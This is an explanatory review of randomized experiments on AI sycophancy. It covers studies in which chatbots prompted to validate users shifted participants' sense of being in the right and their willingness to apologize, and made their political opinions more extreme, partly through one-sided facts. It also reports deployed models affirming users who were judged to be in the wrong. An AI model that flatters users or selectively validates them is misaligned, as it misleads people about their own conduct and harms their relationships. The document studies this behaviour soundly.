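# Randomized experiments on how AI validation changes people's decisions

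## What do these experiments manipulate and measure?

In experiments on AI validation, researchers randomly assign some participants to a chatbot that affirms them and others to one that does not, then compare what the groups believe, intend, choose or trust. Validation here means a response that affirms the user's actions, views or self-image. Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users more than the case warrants. It became a public issue in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model for sycophancy, according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*.

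A typical study takes each participant about twenty minutes. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran one with 800 people, published in *Science* as *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. Participants first read four short descriptions of everyday conflicts, such as one in which somebody kept a party small and a sibling felt left out. Those who have lived through something very similar describe it in a few lines, and the rest leave the study. Software then randomly assigns each remaining participant to a chatbot that treats what they did as justified or one that treats it as wrong, and they discuss the conflict with it over eight turns.

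The participant then rates, on a scale from 1 to 7, how far they were in the right (perceived rightness). They also rate how far they agree that they should apologize, do something to make the situation better, and change certain things about themselves. The average of these three ratings is the repair intention. The participant also answers questions about the chatbot's quality, how far they trust it, and whether they would use it again. In a debriefing at the end, the researchers explain that the chatbot's stance was chosen at random and was not a real judgment of anyone.

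This is a live-chat study. The other common design is the vignette study, in which participants imagine themselves in a written scenario and usually read one fixed reply. Everyone in a group then reads the same words, but about an imagined quarrel rather than one of their own.

Because the researchers assign people to chatbots at random, stubborn people, people with a bad conscience and people who dislike AI should land in both groups in roughly equal numbers. If the groups' average answers differ by more than chance would produce, the difference between the chatbots caused it. A survey could not establish this, because people who already feel they are in the right may seek out a chatbot that agrees with them.

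This inference is limited to averages, so it does not show which individuals changed. The result may reflect any difference between the two chatbots, including ones the researchers didn't intend. A one-point gap also doesn't show whether the first chatbot raised people's ratings or the second lowered them. Finally, the inference covers only the people who took part and the answers they gave. In the live-chat study, the screening step alone removed 881 of 1,713 recruits, and nobody checked afterwards who had actually called their sibling.

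### Four things a reply can validate

Suppose a user writes: "I left my brother out of my birthday dinner because I wanted to keep it small. Most adults don't invite siblings anyway. Now he won't answer my texts." A chatbot could take the user's side in at least four ways.

| What happens in the reply | How it would sound |
|---|---|
| Agreement with a factual claim | "That's right, most adults leave siblings out of their birthday plans." |
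| Endorsement of an action | "Keeping the dinner small was reasonable. You did nothing wrong." |
| Praise of the person | "You clearly think hard about other people's feelings." |
| Selective choice of evidence | "Guests talk more at small dinners, and long guest lists wear hosts out." |

Only the factual claim has an answer someone could look up. Selective evidence is the hardest to catch because every sentence in such a reply may be true. The reply is one-sided because it leaves out how a brother might react.

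These forms do not always occur together, and they can even contradict each other. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and gets the answer "You did what's right for you." The reply contradicts the user's statement but still validates the user. They call the broader behaviour social sycophancy, which they define as affirming the user's actions, perspectives and self-image, whether or not the model accepts any particular claim. The model seldom says outright that the user was right. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) reproduces a reply to a user who asked whether it had been wrong to pretend to a girlfriend for two years to be unemployed. The model described the user's actions as "unconventional" and attributed them to a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

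Experiments on AI validation manipulate different forms of it. Cheng and colleagues varied the AI's endorsement of users' actions. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, varied the affirmation of users' views and reasoning. They note that other researchers have used "sycophancy" to mean agreement with false claims, support for a user's politics, or failure to question how a user frames a problem. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) scored agreement and flattery separately. Two experiments on "sycophantic AI" may therefore have tested rather different things, so their results can differ without contradicting each other.

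### How researchers build a validating chatbot and check it

Researchers usually manipulate validation through a system prompt, which is text placed before the conversation and hidden from the participant. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the Science paper, prints its prompts in full. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4o. The sycophantic AI (in these experiments, a model instructed to affirm the participant) had to respond as someone who finds the user's actions "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable". The other chatbot's prompt used the opposite adjectives. The remaining instructions, which were the same for both, were to use a polite and empathic tone, end the conversation after eight turns, and not suggest any step, such as an apology, unless the participant asked about one.

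Even when only one instruction is changed, the chatbot's replies change in other ways too. The validating chatbot raised the other person's point of view in fewer than a tenth of its replies, much less often than the disapproving one. The instruction about endorsing actions therefore also changed which considerations participants heard.

Models tend to favor the user's view without being asked, which makes it hard to build a neutral AI that takes no side and offers several perspectives. Ibrahim and colleagues first had a model write a reply with no instruction about stance, then needed a second pass to remove the remaining validating language. For their challenging AI, which questions the participant's views, they added a hidden exchange at the start in which a "user" asks the model to point out flaws and contradictions.

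Researchers then have to show that the chatbots behaved as planned. They can run a manipulation check, in which they ask participants how validating or challenging the chatbot was and compare the groups' answers. They can also have a second language model read the conversations and label each reply. Ibrahim and colleagues did both, and also tested the chatbots before any participant used them. Cheng and colleagues had a model label the replies turn by turn. They also gave the same conversation histories to ordinary GPT-4o and GPT-5, which were on sale at the time. These models endorsed the user about as often as the experimental sycophantic AI did, so its rate of endorsement was realistic.

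### What the validating chatbot is compared with

Every effect these experiments report is a difference between two groups, so what it means depends as much on what the group without validation received as on the validation.

For comparison, Cheng and colleagues used a chatbot that disapproved of what the participant had done. This contrast is strong and easy to detect, but it mixes the effect of hearing agreement with the effect of hearing criticism. They did not include a neutral condition because they found that people often read "neutral" replies as implicit approval. Ibrahim and colleagues instead made the neutral AI their main comparison, to separate the effect of affirmation from the effect of not being challenged.

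A third option is to compare against the default model, a commercial model without instructions to be more or less validating. This shows what would change if today's products flattered more, but the default model already validates a good deal, so the difference between the two conditions is smaller to begin with. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* uses a design of this kind, running GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 with a baseline prompt and with a more sycophantic one. The sycophantic prompt increased both agreement and flattery in every task, and made the chatbots more sycophantic than any other model the researchers scored.

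The last comparison is with a no-AI control group, which answers the same questions without talking to an AI. Without this group, an experimenter can tell whether two chatbots have different effects, but not whether either leaves people better or worse off than talking to no AI at all. Ibrahim and colleagues included such a group in their three-week study. The choice of comparison can change an experiment's apparent result.

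### Scales, effect sizes and preregistration

Most outcomes are ratings on 7-point scales. Take two groups of 400 people, with invented numbers. Those who talked to the validating chatbot give their own rightness an average of 5.0, the others give 4.0, and within each group the ratings spread around the average with a standard deviation of 2. The raw difference is one point. Cohen's d divides that difference by the standard deviation:

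d = (5.0 − 4.0) / 2 = 0.5

By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If the ratings are roughly bell-shaped, a d of 0.5 means that about 69% of the validated group score above the other group's average, compared with 50% if there were no effect. For a d of 0.2, the figure is 58%. With 400 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval around the one-point difference runs from about 0.7 to 1.3, so chance alone is a poor explanation for it.

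Papers and news stories often give percentages instead, which can mislead because they depend on how the scale is numbered. On a scale from 1 to 7, going from 4.0 to 5.0 is a 25% increase. If the same seven answers are numbered from 0 to 6, the change is from 3.0 to 4.0, a 33% increase. Cohen's d does not change with the numbering, but it does depend on which standard deviation is used. For outcomes that they measured repeatedly, Ibrahim and colleagues averaged each person's answers over time and divided by the standard deviation of those averages. Averages vary less than single answers, so the same raw gap yields a larger d than it would in a one-off study.

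Preregistration means publicly filing the hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting the data. An experimenter with a dozen outcomes can nearly always find one that differs between groups, and a filed plan shows which ones they predicted would differ. Researchers may still depart from the plan or find that it left choices open. Ibrahim and colleagues list three such points, one of which is that their plan didn't specify which version of Cohen's d to use.

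### The measurement of 11 models

Interest in experiments on people grew out of a measurement of the models themselves. Myra Cheng, a doctoral student in computer science, took up the subject after learning that undergraduates were using AI to draft breakup texts, according to Stanford. Earlier researchers had mostly tested whether models agree with checkable claims. Cheng and colleagues wanted to know how often models side with people in matters that have no answer key, and ran 11 of them, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, on three datasets:

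- 3,027 open questions asking for personal advice, each with an answer from a Reddit user or a professional columnist;
- 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where people ask whether they behaved badly, all of them posts on which readers had ruled against the poster;
- 6,560 statements of problematic actions, for example a plan to paste a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

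The researchers measure the action endorsement rate, which is the number of replies that explicitly affirm the user's action divided by the number that explicitly affirm or explicitly decline to affirm it. GPT-4o labelled the replies to the advice questions and the problematic actions. Two human annotators agreed with each other on 84% of replies when they chose between affirming and not affirming. They agreed on only 49% when they could also label replies as implicit approval or neutral, so the researchers left implicit approvals and neutral replies out of the rate.

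The widely reported finding that AI affirms users "49% more often than humans" refers to a gap of 49 percentage points. On the advice questions, humans affirmed the asker in 39% of cases and the models did so in about 87%, going by the counts in the preprint. That is a gap of 48 points, and more than twice the human rate. A relative increase of 49% would have put the models at only about 58%. For the Reddit posts, a relative increase can't be calculated, because the researchers picked only posts that readers had condemned, which made the human rate 0%. Stanford's account applies the 49 to the advice questions and the Reddit posts together, which fits their gaps of 48 and 51 points. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* gives the figure as "49 percent more likely than a human", which makes the gap sound much smaller than it was. The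 Decoder gives the range in points, from 38 for the lowest model to 55 for the highest.

A second correction, in the opposite direction, is that the affirmation rates of 87% for models and 39% for humans exclude replies without an explicit stance. Those replies were the majority, making up between 57% and 86% of each model's replies and 68% of the human answers. When they are included, the preprint's counts put explicit affirmation at about 25% of all replies for models and 12% for humans. The ratio is still around two, but the gap shrinks to 13 points. The two groups differ most in how often they disapprove, which accounts for much of the original gap. Humans explicitly declined to affirm the asker in 19% of their answers, compared with about 3% for the models.

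On average, the models cleared 51% of the Reddit posters whom readers had judged to be in the wrong. One poster had hung bags of trash on a tree in a park without bins. The top comment explained that visitors are meant to take their trash home, while GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable". The rate ranged from 18% for Gemini to 79% for Qwen. For the problematic actions, the models' average approval rate was 47%, with no human rate for comparison. Some of the models' rates for these actions are based on few replies. GPT-5, for example, took an explicit stance on only 502 of about 6,400 statements.

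Reddit commenters are a debatable baseline. Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned the human baselines in a July 2026 letter to Science, quoted in Simanaitis Says (2026). In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues grant that any single human baseline is imperfect. They defend using outsiders with no stake in the quarrel, arguing that many users expect an AI to act as one, and add that judgments from paid online workers gave a similar result. They leave open how a close friend would have answered.

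All 11 models are now old. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (October 2026) tested newer ones on a related question, how far a user's stated opinion shifts a model's verdict on a short case. It found that Anthropic's Opus 5 did not shift at all, while Sonnet 5 shifted by 17.5 percentage points even on cases it otherwise judged consistently. Across ten models, a fairly confident user moved the verdict about 40 points further on cases where the model's own answers split almost evenly than on other cases. An average over mostly clear cases therefore understates sycophancy in unclear ones, and Cheng and colleagues asked their live-chat participants to recall unclear quarrels, in which there was something to be said for either side.

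## Does a validating AI make people less willing to repair a conflict?

A validating AI makes people less willing to repair a conflict than an AI that tells them they were wrong. In each of three preregistered experiments by Cheng and colleagues, with 2,405 participants in total, people who heard from a validating AI felt more in the right and were less inclined to apologize or make amends than people who heard from a disapproving one. The effect was large in imagined conflicts and considerably smaller in real ones. It is much less certain whether a validating AI also makes people less willing to repair a conflict than a neutral AI would.

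The table gives the results on the 7-point scales described above. Each raw gap is the validating group's average minus the disapproving group's. The values of d are approximate and were estimated from the intervals, assuming equal group sizes.

| Study | Perceived rightness: raw gap | Regression estimate (95% interval) | Repair intention: raw gap | Regression estimate (95% interval) | d for rightness, repair |
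|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a, vignettes, 804 people | +2.04 | 2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | −1.45 | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) | 1.2, −0.9 |
| 2b, vignettes, 801 people | +1.53 | 1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | −1.03 | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) | 0.9, −0.6 |
| 3, live chat, 800 people | +1.04 | 1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) | −0.49 | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) | 0.6, −0.3 |

### Imagined conflicts, warm and machine-like replies

In study 2a, each participant read one of four stories from r/AmITheAsshole and imagined being the person who had posted it. In one story, somebody announces a pregnancy to the family at their brother's house at Christmas, three weeks after the brother's wife had a miscarriage. In another, a 15-year-old tells her mother, at a birthday dinner with the mother's relatives, that her aunt was the one who raised her. The other two concern a teenager who refuses to cook dinner for her aunt and a Christmas present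 so expensive that it embarrasses the recipient's mother. Reddit readers had judged all four posters to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o's responses had cleared them.

The replies came from that disagreement. The validating reply was GPT-4o's own answer. For the disapproving reply, Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite its answer in the same style, using the human commenter's arguments. They then had the model recast both replies in the tone of a close friend, which made four replies to each story. Each participant read one of the four, noted how they might feel and act afterwards, and wrote a message to the other person in the story. Then, still in the role of the poster, they rated how far they were in the right and how willing they were to make amends.

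Based on the preprint's regression tables, the average rightness rating was about 3.3 after a disapproving reply and about 5.3 after a validating one. The midpoint of the scale is 4, so on average the first group leaned toward thinking they were wrong and the second toward thinking they were right. Average repair intention was also on opposite sides of the midpoint, at about 5.2 after a disapproving reply and about 3.8 after a validating one.

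The harshness of the disapproving replies helps explain these large differences. For the Christmas story, the machine-like disapproving reply calls the poster's actions "poorly thought out" and blames such insensitivity for a coolness between the sister-in-law and the poster's family that the story doesn't mention. The validating reply to the same story tells the poster that they acted "as cautiously as possible". Neither group read a more moderate reply.

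The tone made no significant difference to either outcome. The regression estimate for repair (−1.34) differs from the raw gap (−1.45) because it measures the effect of validation in machine-like replies only. When the replies were warm, validation lowered repair intention by a further 0.21 points, or 1.55 in total, and the average of 1.34 and 1.55 is about 1.45. The interval around that extra effect runs from −0.65 to 0.22, so warmth can't account for most of the result, though the study was too small to rule out that it adds half a point. Cheng and colleagues conclude that changing a chatbot's style is unlikely to solve the problem. That seems right for making it less friendly, since validation lowered repair intention by more than a point even when the replies were machine-like.

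### The same replies under a human or an AI label

In study 2b the researchers reused the machine-like replies, all written by an AI, but told some participants that another person had written the reply and others that an AI had. The label had no significant effect on how right participants felt or on their intention to repair the conflict, even though they trusted the supposed human more. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) later found much the same for a banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" in a live chat (*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*).

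Participants who considered the adviser more objective showed a larger rise in their belief that they were right and a larger fall in their intention to repair the conflict. This doesn't establish that seeming objective makes validation more persuasive, because the researchers measured perceived objectivity and did not assign it. Participants who had already accepted the reply's judgment might have called the adviser objective for that reason.

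Vignette study 2b reused the machine-like replies from 2a word for word, but they shifted rightness by about half a point less (1.55 against 2.07). Chance could explain much of the difference, and the changed instructions may have contributed. Whatever the cause, a vignette estimate of two points can't be assumed accurate to the nearest half point.

### A live chat about a real quarrel

In study 3, people discussed one of their own past conflicts with a chatbot instructed to either approve or disapprove of what they had done. They could steer the conversation, argue back, and demand a verdict. The Decoder reproduces two of the researchers' sample chats about leaving a sibling out. The validating chatbot praises the user's efforts at communication, while the disapproving one calls the exclusion unjustified and presses the user to think about how the brother saw it.

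Validation raised perceived rightness by about a point, from roughly 4.1 to 5.1. It lowered the intention to repair the conflict by half a point, from roughly 4.7 to 4.2, so the validated group still leaned slightly towards making amends. At this effect size (d of about 0.26), about 60% of validated participants would be less willing to repair the conflict than the other group's average.

People who had left somebody out scored 0.67 points higher on repair intention than people who had meddled in somebody else's business, a larger gap than the one between the two chatbots. The chatbot's effect still matters because developers control how it responds, unlike the conflicts users bring to it, and their choice applies to every user at once.

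A lower score is not necessarily a mistake. The quarrels were ambiguous, so some participants may have had nothing to apologize for, and the disapproving chatbot may have made some of them feel guilt they didn't deserve. The vignettes had a crowd verdict to compare with, but the live chat did not. The live chat does show that an instruction in a hidden prompt shifted people's judgment of their own conduct by a point.

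Cheng and colleagues also infer that "almost anyone" can be susceptible, because the effects barely changed when they controlled for age, gender, personality and use of AI. Those controls show that the traits don't explain the average effect, but some people could still respond more strongly than others. To check for such differences, the researchers tested whether the effect of validation varied with each trait. They corrected for the number of tests, since a few out of dozens will look significant by chance. The only result that survived the correction was in study 2a, where people with a more positive attitude to AI shifted more in how right they thought they were, but this did not hold up in the live chat.

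The preprint's tables also show that for every extra point on the scale of attitudes to AI, validation lowered repair intention by a further 0.2 points, both in study 2a (p = 0.005) and in the live chat (p = 0.015). Neither result passes the correction by itself, but two separate samples produced nearly the same number, which would seldom happen by chance. Validation may well have a larger effect on people who like AI.

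### Why real quarrels moved people less

The effect on rightness was half as large in the live chat as in study 2a, and the effect on repair intention was a third as large. The researchers never compared imagined and real conflicts within one experiment, and the studies differ in several ways, so the reasons for the smaller effects have to be inferred.

The most likely explanation is that people know much more about their own quarrels. A participant in a vignette study reads a paragraph about a stranger's Christmas and then a reply that interprets it, so the reply makes up a good part of what they know about the situation. Someone who recalls a fight with their own sister knows the history of the relationship. They have often heard the sister's side already, perhaps from her, and have had months to settle on a view, so one more opinion should influence them less.

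The choice of quarrels probably contributed too, though it is harder to tell in which direction. In the vignettes, the disapproving replies had a strong case because readers had already condemned the poster. In the live study, the disapproving chatbot had a weaker case because the quarrels were ambiguous, and the user could contradict it. However, the researchers chose ambiguous quarrels because people's beliefs about them are easier to shift.

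The studies also differed in the order of tasks. Participants in the vignette studies wrote their message to the other person before they gave their ratings. After arguing that they were right or conceding that they were wrong, they may have felt bound to rate themselves accordingly. Participants in the live chat wrote only about their impression of the AI.

The effect on repair intention shrank more than the effect on rightness between study 2a and the live chat. Each extra point of rightness went with about 0.7 points less willingness to make amends in study 2a, and about 0.5 points less in the live chat. One possible reason is that apologizing in a story is easy and follows directly from being in the wrong. In life, people also apologize for reasons other than guilt, such as wanting the next family dinner to be bearable, and pride can keep them from apologizing even when they know they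 were at fault. Some of the quarrels may also have ended years before, with nothing left to repair. In real conflicts like these, changing someone's mind about who was right has less influence on whether they intend to make amends.

The half-point drop in the live chat is therefore a better guide to how a chatbot might affect actual quarrels than the vignette results, which mainly show that the direction of the effect holds across different materials.

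### What people wrote to the other person

In addition to the ratings above, Cheng and colleagues examined the letters participants wrote to the other person. Of the participants who had read a disapproving reply, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a validating reply.

Participants in the vignette studies wrote these letters to characters such as the sister-in-law in the Christmas story. Nobody in the live chat wrote to the sibling or friend they had fallen out with. The Decoder gives the percentages right after the results for both the vignettes and the live chat, without saying who wrote the letters, so a reader could easily think that half of the validated participants had refused to apologize to a real person.

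The letters moved in the same direction as the ratings, as one would expect from the instructions, which asked for a message of at least two sentences "explaining why you are in the right or in the wrong". Participants therefore had to judge themselves, and a letter that admits fault expresses nearly the same judgment as a low rightness rating.

The letters are best treated as a second measure of judgment about an imagined conflict. Cheng and colleagues call them an "exploratory behavioral measure". "Exploratory" is fair, but "behavioral" overstates what they measure, because nobody sent the letters and participants didn't have to set aside their own pride to apologize on behalf of a stranger for something that happened to other people. The letters do contain some information that the ratings lack, since composing an apology takes more effort than clicking on a number, and a participant could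 tick "I should apologize" and then write a letter full of excuses.

### Do validated users lose sight of the other person?

Cheng and colleagues propose a partial explanation for their results. A validating chatbot seldom mentions the other person's perspective, so users focus more on their own side and see less reason to make amends. They cite earlier psychological research in which focusing on themselves made people less willing to repair harm they had done.

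The evidence for the first step is good. The researchers had GPT-4o label every chatbot reply in the live chats according to whether it explained why someone else might feel or think differently. Fewer than a tenth of the validating chatbot's replies did so. The gap between the chatbots was significant in every turn except the scripted greeting and the goodbye (turns two to seven). Two experts checked 100 of the labels, and one agreed with 85% of them and the other with 94%.

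The labels do not test the later steps, because they describe what the chatbots wrote, not what the participants thought. Stanford University quotes the senior author, Dan Jurafsky, as saying that sycophancy makes users "more self-centered, more morally dogmatic". The rightness ratings give some support to the claim that users become more dogmatic. Testing whether they become more self-centered would require measuring how much attention participants paid to the other person, and these experiments measured that attention only in the chatbots' replies.

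The participants who were told they had done wrong also heard more about the other person's side. A chatbot that has to call the user's conduct unjustified needs a reason, and the obvious one is that somebody got hurt. Either the disapproval or the other person's perspective could have made participants more willing to apologize.

The vignettes contain a hint that the verdict matters more than whether the reply mentions the other person. The validating reply to the Christmas story mentions the sister-in-law's loss and says it is normal for her to be upset, but concludes that the poster should not feel guilty. The vignette studies still produced the largest effects. This is one reply among several, and the researchers do not report how much it contributed to the average, so it can't refute the explanation. It does show that a reply can mention the other side and still validate the user completely.

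A direct test would separately vary whether the reply validates the participant and whether it discusses the other person's point of view. One group would get a validating reply that explains the sister-in-law's point of view at length, and another would get a validating reply that never mentions it. Two more groups would get disapproving replies, one with her point of view and one without. If validation makes people less willing to apologize mainly because the reply ignores the other person, then adding the sister-in-law's point of view to the validating reply should restore much of that willingness.

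### A null result against a neutral AI

Ibrahim and colleagues measured what participants thought of the other person in a conflict in a preregistered study of 1,099 people, described in a footnote and a supplement to their paper. In their three-week experiment, people who used a validating AI had reported less satisfaction with their social lives, and one possible cause was that the chats had lowered their opinion of the people they discussed. In the preregistered study, participants who had a single conversation with the validating AI did not blame the other person more than those who had talked to a neutral AI, and their perspective-taking was no lower.

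This result counts against a moderate effect on blame or perspective-taking but leaves room for a slight one. If the two groups were about equal in size, the study had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.17. It would almost certainly have detected an effect as large as the one on repair intention in the live chat, about 0.26, but would have missed an effect half that size about 40% of the time.

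The validating AI did not detectably reduce users' perspective-taking, which is hard to reconcile with the narrowing-of-attention explanation. The neutral AI offered several perspectives, so its users should have heard more about the other side. In the three-week experiment, the validating AI's advice was also more self-focused and less prosocial than the other chatbots' advice. If people simply absorbed the focus of the replies they read, perspective-taking should have suffered among users of the validating AI.

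The null result does not contradict the findings on repair, however, because the two teams compared validation with different things. The gap that Cheng and colleagues measured can be split into two parts:

validating − disapproving = (validating − neutral) + (neutral − disapproving)

In the live chat, the validated group averaged 5.1 on rightness and the group that was told off averaged 4.1, a gap of about one point. If a neutral chatbot would have left people at 4.9 (an invented figure), validation would account for only 0.2 points of the gap and being told off for the other 0.8. With a neutral average of 4.3, the shares would be reversed. The data are consistent with either case, since no group in the experiment talked to a neutral chatbot. If people hear approval in neutral replies, as Cheng and colleagues found, a neutral group might have ended up close to the validated one. However,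 the replies used by Ibrahim and colleagues were more thoroughly neutral and may have sounded less approving.

The studies also measure different outcomes, which may matter more. Take the user from the earlier example who left a brother out of a birthday dinner. After a validating chat, the user may decide that keeping the dinner small was reasonable and that no apology is due, yet still understand why the brother was hurt and not think he was wrong to be. On the scales used by Cheng and colleagues, this user's rightness would go up and their repair intention would go down, but the scales used by Ibrahim and colleagues would show no change. People can blame themselves less without blaming the other person more, especially in the mild misunderstandings that the live-chat study asked for.

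Both sets of results fit the idea that a validating AI changes how people judge their own conduct but has little effect on how they see the other person. That would also explain why a validating reply can mention the sister-in-law's grief and still have its effect. This is a conjecture, because no participant answered both sets of questions. It is also unclear how much of the half-point drop in willingness to repair comes from validation and how much from not being scolded. Separating the two would require asking the three repair questions of people who had discussed a quarrel of their own with a neutral AI.

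## Does validation make beliefs more extreme or more confident?

A short chat with a validating AI can make people's political opinions slightly more extreme and leave people more certain of them. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) found both effects across three experiments with 3,285 participants. Their control group talked to an AI about cats and dogs, which let the researchers separate the effect of agreement from the effect of contradiction. This was not possible in the experiments on apologies. The evidence that validation also raises people's opinion of themselves is weaker. Rathje and colleagues found a rise after brief chats, but Ibrahim and colleagues found no clear one after three weeks.

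### Extremity, certainty and self-rating

Extremity is the distance between a person's opinion and the neutral middle of the scale:

extremity = |rating − midpoint|

A researcher who tracks only average support for a policy can miss people becoming more extreme. Hypothetically, if one person rates their support for gun control at 80 out of 100 and another at 20, both have an extremity of 30, which is their distance from the midpoint. If a chatbot moves the supporter to 90 and the opponent to 10, both become more extreme, but their average support is still 50.

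Certainty is how sure people are of their opinion, wherever it lies on the scale. The supporter could stay at 80 while going from fairly sure to completely sure. Someone at 50 can be certain that both sides are wrong.

Rathje and colleagues measured how far participants thought they were "better than average" on desirable traits such as intelligence and empathy. These self-ratings don't concern the topic of the chat, so a chatbot that agrees with somebody about immigration could raise them without changing that person's view of immigration.

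The word "overconfidence" in the paper's title fits the self-ratings better than it fits certainty. Certainty is overconfidence only when it exceeds how often the person is right, and opinions on abortion can't be scored as right or wrong. Self-ratings allow a rough check, because if nearly everyone in an ordinary group claims to be more intelligent than the typical member, some of them must be wrong, though the ratings don't show which ones.

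### Gun control, abortion and a chat about pets

Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, describes the three designs:

| Experiment | Participants | Models | Conversations compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,083 | GPT-4o | Validating, challenging, default, pets |
| 2 | 1,019 | GPT-5 | The same four |
| 3 | 1,183 | GPT-5, Claude, Gemini | Validating and challenging, each with and without facts; pets |

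In the first experiment, Americans rated their agreement with gun control and their certainty, discussed the topic briefly with GPT-4o, and then gave both ratings again. One group talked to a validating chatbot, instructed to affirm the participant's perspective. Another talked to a challenging chatbot, instructed to question the participant's beliefs and open them up to other views. A third group talked to the default GPT-4o. The second experiment repeated this with abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

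When people rate something before and after a chat, they seldom give exactly the same answer twice, and those who start near the end of the scale tend to move toward the middle. The group that chatted about pets shows how much ratings change for reasons like these.

Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, quotes the effect sizes from the preprint. They appear to come from the first experiment, since Iyer describes its gun-control design alongside them. The validating chatbot raised extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04. The challenging chatbot lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group.

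These changes are small. If the points are hundredths of the full scale, they equal about 0.16 of a step on a 7-point scale for extremity and 0.24 of a step for certainty. They could still matter in a divided population, because the two camps move in opposite directions. If supporters and opponents of gun control each moved outward by 2.68 points, the gap between them would grow by more than five points.

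The average probably understates how far some people moved. Participants who already gave the most extreme answer couldn't go any further on the scale, and such answers are common on polarizing topics. This limit didn't apply with the challenging chatbot, because people at the ends of the scale could still move toward the middle.

If both figures are differences from the control group, the validating and challenging groups ended up about five points apart in extremity (2.68 + 2.28 = 4.96). Validation accounts for slightly more than half of that gap and contradiction for the rest. Comparing only these two groups would therefore have shown an effect nearly twice as large as that of validation alone.

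According to the abstract, chatbots that validated users raised the extremity and certainty of their beliefs across the experiments, and chatbots that challenged users lowered both. The abstract also reports the rise in self-ratings but doesn't include its size or the experiment that produced it, so that result deserves less weight than the other two.

Less extreme beliefs aren't necessarily better. A chatbot that challenges users and moves everyone toward the middle would also move people away from well-founded opinions, and these experiments don't distinguish well-founded opinions from badly founded ones.

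### The default model

Rathje and colleagues had predicted that GPT-4o without instructions would also make people more extreme, but it did not do so significantly. This result is the most relevant to ordinary use, since few people instruct a chatbot to agree with them.

Unlike the pet group, the validated group heard agreement and spent several minutes thinking about gun control. Either difference could explain the main effect. The people who talked to the default model also thought about gun control, so if thinking about the issue were enough to make opinions more extreme, their opinions should have become more extreme too.

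That argument depends on how small an effect the experiment could detect. With about 270 people in each group, a simple comparison of two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d = 0.24. Using the ratings from before the chat makes smaller differences detectable, but the experiment could still have missed a slight effect of the default model. Also, a significant rise in one group and a non-significant rise in another do not prove that the two groups differ.

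Iyer concludes that the default model did not behave like a sycophantic chatbot in this setting. Participants' opinions alone can't establish that, since a model may flatter people without changing their minds. In quarrels, default GPT-4o did take the user's side. A plausible reason for the difference is that developers train models to be even-handed about contested politics but take less care with personal disputes.

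The null result for the default model may not hold for other topics. In a task where people try to discover a hidden rule, *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) found that a default model inflated people's confidence about as much as an explicitly sycophantic one.

### One-sided facts and praise

A validating chatbot usually both approves of the user's opinion and gives reasons for holding it. In the third experiment, Rathje and colleagues separated the two by running each instructed chatbot in two versions, one that gave facts about the topic and one that only agreed or disagreed.

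The validating version without facts might tell someone who favors stricter gun laws that their concern makes sense and that they have clearly thought about it. The version with facts might describe states where gun deaths fell after a new law and leave out the states where they didn't.

Rathje and colleagues found that when the chatbots gave facts, people who talked to the validating one ended up with more extreme beliefs than people who talked to the challenging one. They found no difference in extremity when the chatbots gave no facts. They conclude that one-sided facts cause most of the change in extremity and certainty, and that validation causes most of the enjoyment.

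Facts can have this effect even on somebody who reasons well. Suppose a person thinks it 60% likely that a law would reduce gun deaths, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. The chatbot then presents three true and independent facts, each of them 1.5 times as likely to turn up if the law works as if it doesn't. The person should multiply the odds by 1.5 three times:

1.5 × 1.5³ ≈ 5.1

Odds of 5.1 to 1 are a probability of about 84%. Three equally strong facts on the other side would have cancelled out the chatbot's three and left the person at 60%. Everything the chatbot wrote was true, and the person's only error was treating the three facts as a fair sample. Praise is much weaker evidence, especially if the person suspects that the chatbot would have praised the opposite opinion too.

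The actual shift is a few points, far smaller than in this example. Most Americans have heard the main arguments about guns many times, so a chatbot can tell them little they haven't already taken into account.

The evidence for this explanation is incomplete. Iyer reports a comparison between a validating chatbot that gave supporting facts and a challenging chatbot that gave opposing facts. The difference could come mainly from the opposing facts, which may have been newer to participants and made them more moderate. Comparing each chatbot with the pet group would show how much each one contributed. It would also help to know whether the difference between the chatbots was significantly larger with facts than without them.

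No version of the chatbot praised people and then gave them facts from both sides. Testing that combination would show most directly whether balanced information removes the effect of validation on opinions.

Bare agreement may have no effect on political opinions, yet the chatbot's verdict seemed to matter a good deal in the quarrels. The kind of question may explain the difference. Someone who wonders whether they treated their brother badly wants an outsider's judgment, so they can treat the chatbot's verdict as evidence. People with a view on abortion already know that millions agree with them and millions disagree, so they learn almost nothing from one more opinion. This is a conjecture, since nobody has run both kinds of conversation in a single experiment.

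If a developer removed the compliments but left the choice of facts alone, the chatbot would be less pleasant and people's opinions would be about as extreme as before. Balancing the facts while keeping the friendly manner should do more to moderate opinions, with less loss of enjoyment.

### Who seems biased

Participants regarded the validating chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased, even though Rathje and colleagues had instructed both to take a particular side. People apparently judged a chatbot's bias by how far its position was from their own.

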